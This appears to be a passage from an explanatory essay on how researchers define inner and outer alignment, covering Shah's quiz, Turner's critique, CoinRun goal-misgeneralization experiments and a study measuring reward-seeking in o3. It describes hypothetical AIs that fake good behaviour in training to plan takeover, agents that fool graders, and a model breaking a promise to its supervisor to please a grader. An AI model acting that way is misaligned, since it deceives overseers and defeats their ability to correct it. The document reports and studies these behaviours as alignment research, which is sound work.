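In the first scenario, engineers train an AI to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Human programmers check each one, and the AI earns a reward when they accept it. The programmers always judge correctly during training. Once deployed, the AI builds farms where it forces humans to spend all day accepting pull requests that add useless print statements. The second scenario is the same, except that the AI had noticed it was in training and wrote useful code to fool people while it planned to take over the world.

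Most of the researchers called the first scenario outer misalignment, and nearly all called the second inner misalignment. Shah argued that these answers are inconsistent, because the second scenario is the first with more detail. Anyone who is sure the second is inner misalignment should call the first inner or ambiguous.

The quiz is weak evidence about the field. The group was small, Shah gave no exact counts, and the researchers changed their minds quickly once they discussed it. The two common answers also need not conflict. One reader said they found the first scenario ambiguous but much more likely to be outer misalignment, and someone with that view could consistently give both answers. Shah doubted that this explained the results, because he expected most people to find the deceptive story fairly likely from the start.

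His stronger point, which doesn't depend on the quiz, is that both scenarios are hard to classify even with all the facts. The farms are an inner failure if the engineers' objective was useful code as judged by a programmer, but an outer failure if it was the probability that a programmer clicks "accept". Both objectives gave the same results on the training data, so that data can't be used to determine which one the engineers had. Classifying the scenarios by the quality of the feedback also requires deciding what good feedback is. If it means rewarding good code, both scenarios are inner failures, but if it means rewarding good code written for good reasons, the second becomes an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded a trick.

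Shah therefore advised people to stop sorting failures into outer and inner, except in a few simple cases. He thought the ideas were more useful for structuring a plan in which researchers decide what counts as good feedback, build a process that provides it, then look for new situations in which the AI would act badly and fix that behavior. Even when describing such a plan, he would rather talk about feedback quality and data distribution than outer and inner alignment.

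*On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* also treats the terms as two parts of a safety proposal. Its version of outer alignment requires a way of giving rewards that would lead to good outcomes if this particular AI maximized them as well as it could. This is much easier to satisfy than Hubinger's condition, which covers perfect training and infinite data. Alex Turner, however, thought the split made for a bad plan. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary, *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), he argued against trying to capture what we want in a loss function and then getting an AI to care only about that. He saw an unnecessary difficulty or assumption at every step.

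### Byrnes's defense of the distinction

Researcher Steven Byrnes defended the distinction for training in which the reward depends only on the AI's outward behavior. Suppose a programmer wants an AI that tries to do X but ends up with one that tries to do something else. Either the AI was rewarded in training for doing the wrong thing, which Byrnes calls an outer failure, or it was rewarded for doing the right thing but did it for the wrong reasons, which he calls an inner failure.

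The distinction helps the programmer decide what to fix. If the AI already gets the reward exactly when it does X, replacing that reward with another one based on behavior can only make things worse, so the programmer has to change something else, such as the training environment. Byrnes applied the test to Shah's quiz and called both scenarios inner misalignment, because training never rewarded behavior that the programmers didn't want.

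Shah replied that most real failures would be a mixture of the two, and asked how many pieces of bad feedback it takes before a failure counts as outer. Byrnes's defense of the terms is limited. He thinks rewarding outward behavior alone is almost certainly a terrible plan for powerful AI, and that "inner" and "outer" lose their meaning once the reward also depends on the AI's thoughts. He also endorsed Turner's title and didn't think anyone should look for separate solutions to the two problems. Within those limits, his defense seems right, because anyone reading a training log can check whether a reward went to the wrong behavior without having to decide what the model's objective was.

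### How the terms are used now

The broad sense gained ground even among people who had defended the narrow one. In 2020, Ngo told Wentworth that an inner alignment problem requires a mesa-optimizer. But in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo (2022) equated inner alignment failure with goal misgeneralization, in which a model behaves competently in a new environment but does something undesirable that the original reward function would give a low score. This definition describes behavior and doesn't mention mesa-optimizers. Ngo offered it as a starting point, and still preferred to think about goals represented inside the network when considering more advanced systems.

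Hubinger's own use of the terms has also changed. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) describes inner alignment as "the problem of ensuring models don't generalize in misaligned ways". This is close to Shah's meaning, although Hubinger adds that models should behave well for the right reasons, which keeps some of the earlier interest in what happens inside them. His use of "outer alignment" has changed more. In 2020 he used it for a property of an objective function, and in 2025 he uses it for the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers.

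In the essay, the mesa-optimizer is still one of several routes to inner misalignment. Hubinger recalls three that he listed in early 2024, each with his estimate of the chance that it would be catastrophic: pretraining alone producing a misaligned model (5–10%, since lowered to 1–5%), reinforcement learning bringing out a misaligned persona (10–15%), and long-horizon reinforcement learning creating agents that pursue their own long-term goals (20–25%). He identifies only the last with the threat he and his coauthors described in 2019. A reader who understood "inner alignment" in its 2019 sense would therefore miss much of what he is discussing.

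Other recent writers are divided. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, uses the broad sense and presents goal misgeneralization as the form the inner alignment problem takes. MIT's *Week 3*, a page from a course on AI alignment, lists mesa-optimization as one failure of inner alignment, alongside goal misgeneralization and deceptive alignment. But Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, still teaches students the narrow sense, in which the problem is that a mesa-optimizer's objective may not match the cost function used in training.

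*Misaligned by Design* (2025) uses "inner" and "outer" differently. It models a classifier as if it solved an outer problem, learning how likely each answer is, and an inner problem, choosing an output given those probabilities. The paper cites Hubinger and colleagues for the analogy but does not claim that its classifier is a mesa-optimizer.

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has no entry for inner or outer alignment. It has "goal misspecification", for an objective that is an imperfect proxy for what the developer intended, and "goal misgeneralisation", for a system that learns a goal consistent with its training data but generalizes wrongly. These terms cover most of the same problems, and a reader can understand them without knowing what a mesa-optimizer is.

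The word "alignment" on its own has also taken on several meanings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users or society as a whole. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) uses "the alignment problem" for any mismatch between what people really want and the stand-in objective a system learns from, which is roughly what Hubinger and colleagues called the outer alignment problem in 2019. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that the word can refer to different targets, and *The Shadow Self* (2026) says that researchers use "value misalignment" ambiguously and inconsistently.

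People also use "alignment" both for how well present models behave and for the problem of controlling far more capable ones. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher David Dalrymple finds current models more aligned than he had expected, while Jan Leike says the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models aren't really superhuman. Hubinger uses the word both ways in his essay. He describes most language models of late 2025 as pretty well aligned, but describes alignment as unsolved in the title.

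## Whether precise definitions help alignment research

The two main reasons to define terms carefully are that shared definitions might save researchers time in understanding one another and might help them decide which problems to work on. The evidence for the second benefit is better, though some of it suggests that a rough definition would have done just as well.

### The cost of explaining and the cost of understanding

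In *Research Debt* (2017), Chris Olah, known for studying the insides of neural networks, and Shan Carter compare unclear research to technical debt in programming, where shortcuts save time now but create more work later. Researchers take on research debt when they publish ideas without fully digesting or explaining them, so every newcomer has to do that work alone. Distillation, which means reworking ideas to make them easier to understand, removes this debt. Olah and Carter think it can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery.

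Their model starts with N researchers who all want to understand one another's work. Each researcher puts effort *a* into writing one explanation, however many people read it, and effort *b* into understanding each of the other N − 1 explanations, so the total effort per researcher is *a* + *b*(N − 1). Writers can often reduce *b* by increasing *a*, and this is more worthwhile the more readers they have. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 28 hours in all.

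In a hypothetical field of 50 researchers, one spends 10 extra hours defining the terms in a paper, which saves each of the other 49 half an hour of reading. Together they save 24.5 hours, so the field gains 14.5 hours overall. If fewer than 20 people had read the paper, the field would have lost time.

This calculation assumes that everyone knows which definition applies. If the paper gives an old term a new meaning and the old meanings stay in use, later readers must also work out which meaning the writer intends. If this takes each of the 49 readers 15 minutes, they lose 12.25 hours and the net gain shrinks to 2.25 hours. At 20 minutes each, the field would have been better off without the new definition. Readers may also lose this time again with every new paper that uses the term.

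Three meanings of "inner alignment" stayed in use after Hubinger's post, *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. In April 2022, a call for student entries to an AI Safety Distillation Contest linked to the post, and Arike's comparison of the three meanings was a contest entry. This probably means both that the post was worth building on and that it left readers with a lot of work.

Olah and Carter also argue that trouble explaining an idea is often a sign that one doesn't understand it as well as one could, which is a better defense of the post. Because Hubinger wrote his definitions down, readers could find the circularity in them and the trouble with behavioral objectives. Both would have been much harder to spot in a loose phrase.

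### Evidence from jargon

The nearest evidence from other sciences concerns jargon. Martínez and Mammola (2021), in *Specialized terminology limits the citability of scientific papers*, examined 21,486 articles on caves, a subject that draws on many disciplines and whose researchers often disagree about terms. According to Science's *Want other scientists to cite you?* (2021), Martínez and Mammola counted as jargon about 1,500 words and acronyms taken from glossaries. The more jargon an article had in its title and abstract, the fewer citations it received. Citations dropped steeply once jargon made up 1% of the abstract, or two words in an abstract of 200.

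This correlation is weak evidence about whether definitions help. A word on the list counts as jargon whether the article defines it well, badly or not at all. Articles with a lot of jargon may also have narrower subjects, which would attract fewer citations however they were worded. Citations are also a poor measure of clarity. *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* tested common advice about abstracts and found that following half of it, including the advice to be brief and clear, was associated with fewer citations.

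"Inner alignment" has several meanings, as some acronyms do. *The growth of acronyms in the scientific literature* gives the example of "UA", which has 18 meanings in medicine. A doctor who sees it in a lab report can probably guess that it means urinalysis and not unstable angina. Context helps less with "inner alignment", because its meanings apply to the same models and often agree on whether a model is inner aligned.

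### Eleven plans, four questions

A distinction can also draw attention to a neglected problem. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) thought that most writing on such proposals had concentrated on outer alignment and neglected inner alignment. He therefore judged each proposal on both. He also assessed competitiveness, asking whether a leading developer could use the training method without losing its lead and whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

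Two of the proposals show what separating inner from outer alignment can reveal. Both use imitative amplification, in which a human answers questions with a model's help and engineers train the model to imitate the answers, repeating the process as the model improves. With perfect training, the model would eventually answer like an enormous tree of humans consulting one another, so outer alignment depends on whether such a tree would behave well.

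One proposal adds regular inspections for deceptive or catastrophic behavior. The other makes the inspector's judgment part of the training, so that the model learns to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe. Hubinger concluded that both should have the same outer alignment properties. They differ in how they guard against inner alignment failures, and someone who asked only about the training objective would have missed that difference.

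But Hubinger published this comparison in May 2020, almost six months before his seven definitions, and it describes both terms informally. The comparison is good evidence for distinguishing inner from outer alignment, but weaker evidence that researchers needed to define either term precisely.

### An agent that ran past the coin

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) used one of the seven definitions in experiments. They wanted to show that a trained agent could keep its skills in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal, which to their knowledge nobody had demonstrated before.

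Researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left and earns a reward by getting past enemies and obstacles and reaching a coin at the far right. They trained the agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They also tried a version of Hubinger's maze idea, with a piece of cheese as the reward. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was.

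Low reward alone wouldn't distinguish this agent from one that had forgotten how to jump. Koch and colleagues therefore counted failures of capability, where the agent died or got stuck, separately from failures of objective, where it reached the end but missed the coin. They then trained more agents with the coin in a random place 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the time. Failures of objective became rarer as this share rose. One reader pointed out that 2% was enough to cut them to about a third, but that failures of capability had become more common. These opposite changes would have partly cancelled out in a measure of reward alone.

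Distinguishing failures of capability from pursuit of the wrong goal helps researchers choose which problems to work on. An incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while an agent that skillfully pursues the wrong goal becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Failures of capability might also disappear as models get larger, without special effort, which is a reason to work on the problem of wrong goals.

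The name "objective robustness" let Koch and colleagues study the failure without claiming that their agent was a mesa-optimizer. They said an agent had a goal if describing it that way helped to predict its behavior, whether or not the agent represented the goal internally. One reader liked that this avoided having to choose a single meaning of "inner alignment". But when Koch and Langosco presented the results on the forum in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), the researcher Neel Nanda still used the broader term, commenting that he would be excited to see more empirical work "around inner alignment".

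They later dropped the name anyway, and a revised version of the paper adopted Rohin Shah's proposed term, "goal misgeneralization", to avoid confusion with reward misspecification and to avoid having two terms for one phenomenon. The old name was open to that confusion because "objective" can also mean the reward function, which was not at fault. The revised version also states that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization and that the experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

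#### A better test for goals

The revision also replaced the informal test for a goal with a calculation that compares two explanations of an observed path through a grid. In one, an agent is heading for some square and occasionally makes mistakes. In the other, a "device" without a goal moves by fixed rules based on what is in front of it. The researchers tested the method on paths they had generated themselves. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading reliably to the wrong square came from an agent, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random.

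This partly answers the objection that no agent could ever fail at its own behavioral objective. The method considers only goals of reaching some square, so wandering can't count as Robot B's goal, and the robot could count as lost. But someone has to choose the list of possible goals. The researchers acknowledge that this is generally hard, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

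They also looked more closely at the CoinRun agent's actor, which chooses its moves, and its critic, which estimates how much reward is coming. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept moving right through it every time. "Get to the end of the level" was therefore a slightly wrong description of what the actor does, and "move right" fits better. The critic's estimates suggest a different goal from the actor's moves, so even this small agent may not have a single objective to find.

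Other researchers also worked on the problem. Shah, Varma, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the CoinRun result and found that the agent learned to go for the coin anywhere if the coin's position had varied within just the last 20% of the level during training. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that another agent, trained only with the coin on the right, learned the correct goal by continuing to train in new levels without reward information.

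### Defining a property by how to measure it

A more recent example concerns language models. Engineers train many of them with a grader, an automated process that scores their outputs. A model might learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, instead of what its developers intend. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, nobody can tell from a model's outputs which of the two it learned.

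Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking and measure it by how much a model's behavior changes when its beliefs about the grader change. They make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers some feature *f* and the developers prefer its opposite. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. If *R* is how often a copy's output has the feature, the basic measure is

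*R*(grader prefers *f*, developers prefer not-*f*) − *R*(grader prefers not-*f*, developers prefer *f*).

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to give two authorities conflicting preferences because, in early trials that gave only one authority's preference, models assumed that other authorities shared it. For example, one model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

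Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish its task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when its documents said the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 24% of the time when they said the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

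This is probably the best case for precise definitions, because the researchers can track the property through training without deciding whether it is an inner or outer failure, or whether the model contains a search. Even someone who would call the property something else can use the measurements.

The definition does not distinguish a model whose final goal is approval from one that seeks approval to protect another goal, though the second may stop behaving well as soon as nobody can correct it. A low score may mean only that the documents failed to change the model's beliefs. The evidence of growth comes from a single training run.

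### Turner's case against the split

A definition can also lead researchers to work on the wrong problem. Turner makes this objection to any plan that solves outer alignment first and inner alignment second.

Suppose engineers want an AI that makes diamonds. They build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan would produce, and they train the AI to find plans with high scores. If the training works perfectly, the AI cares about scores, not diamonds, so it would prefer a plan that fools the grader if that plan scored higher than one that really produces diamonds. Turner was 95% confident that any such grader would have flaws that allow this. The engineers would therefore need a grader that even a superintelligent AI could not fool, after giving the AI a reason to try. Turner thinks that building such a grader and training the AI to care about its scores may each be harder than the whole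 alignment problem.

Turner thinks the objective doesn't need to express what people want. Training adjusts a network step by step, and Turner compares the loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the finished statue. Engineers could, for example, use whatever rewards produce an AI that cares directly about diamonds. Turner adds that humans are the only known minds with values humans can live with, and they did not get those values by adopting a perfect grading procedure.

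This is a strong argument against making outer alignment, as Hubinger defined it in 2020, a requirement for safety. But engineers who use rewards to shape an agent still need to know what kind of agent they are producing. In CoinRun, the reward was for reaching the coin, but training produced an agent that moves right. Turner's approach makes a perfect objective unnecessary, but it still needs something like the study of goal misgeneralization.

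Turner also doesn't object to every use of the terms. The essay quotes Christiano, who uses them mostly for this kind of two-step plan and doesn't think one can generally tell which part of a system is outer alignment and which is inner.

### Dividing a problem by parts or by properties

A commenter on Demski's 2021 diagram had a different complaint about the split, arguing that a good division would tie each subproblem to only one or a few parts of the system. Outer alignment would ideally depend only on the training objective, and inner alignment only on the network's architecture, its starting parameters and the training algorithm. Separate teams could then work on different parts without undoing one another's progress.

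CoinRun does not fit this ideal. Koch and colleagues reduced the failure by moving the coin in a few percent of the training levels, without changing the reward, the network or the algorithm. The training data matters as much as anything on the commenter's list for inner alignment, and it also affects capability.

Demski agreed that a division by parts would be better if anyone could find one, but he thought a division by properties was still useful. His example was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Its inventor listed desirable properties, then built systems that had one property each, then systems with several, and finally one with all of them. The finished method has no separate parts that correspond to the properties. Demski argued that a system with objective robustness could similarly teach researchers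 something even if they couldn't combine it with anyone else's work.

That is a good reason to study the properties one at a time. It also shows that Hubinger's arrows guarantee little, because building one system with all the properties may require starting again, as it did with logical induction.

### Training stories

Hubinger came to think that inner and outer alignment were too narrow for judging every plan. He proposed a wider frame, the training story, which describes how engineers expect training to go and what kind of model they expect to get. Its training goal describes how the desired model would work internally and why it would be safe and useful. Its training rationale explains why training should produce that model rather than another that fits the data equally well.

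For example, engineers might hope that a cat classifier will recognize cats by the same visual cues people use. Describing how they hope the model works matters because another model could get the same scores while being an agent that pursues classifying cats as an end in itself, and it might do alarming things to classify more of them.

One of the 11 proposals, Microscope AI, shows why a wider frame might help. Engineers would train a model purely to predict data, then study its insides to learn what it had discovered. They don't want this model to optimize anything, so it makes little sense to ask whether it optimizes the right objective. In a training story, the goal is a pure predictor that uses concepts humans can understand, and the rationale is that training may favor such a model because it is simple. *Summarize an Alignment Proposal in the form of a Training Story* reprints a worked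 example from Hubinger in which engineers look inside the model mostly to check that this tendency is strong enough, so that they can halt training if they find signs of an agent.

Within this frame, inner and outer alignment apply to only one training goal, a model that optimizes for its loss or reward function.

One commenter asked whether Hubinger was abandoning the 2019 vocabulary. He said he wasn't, and that it was still very good for the case it described. The commenter then asked why the old terms didn't suit GPT-3, an OpenAI language model trained in a fairly standard way. Hubinger replied that the training method was not the problem. GPT-3's loss measures how well it predicts text, but most people who are optimistic about language models hope the models will learn something better than optimizing for predictive accuracy. Pointing out that such a model might not optimize for its loss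 doesn't help these people, because they never wanted it to.

The commenter tried to defend the older terms by admitting that "the base objective" is ambiguous. A language model's base objective might be accurate prediction in general, accurate prediction on one particular dataset, or reward itself, in which case the model would tamper with its reward if it could. A model would then count as misaligned if its goal matched none of the reasonable readings. The commenter thought the ambiguity was a reason to take inner alignment seriously, because anyone who expects a model to learn "the" training goal has to say which goal they mean and why the model wouldn't learn one of the others.

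The commenter also worried that looser language would make it easier for people to reassure themselves. Under the older terms, anyone building a very powerful AI has to admit that they haven't solved outer alignment, because a philosopher could easily find differences between their objective and human values. With training stories, the commenter expected many people to offer sophisticated versions of "It just does what I meant it to do".

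The commenter admitted having little experience to base this on. Another reader replied that alignment researchers already have to guard against comforting stories, and that the name "training stories" at least makes the danger obvious. Hubinger's format also requires a training goal to describe how the model works, and researchers can sometimes check that description. The description for the cat classifier turned out to be partly wrong, because image classifiers do not rely on quite the same cues as people.
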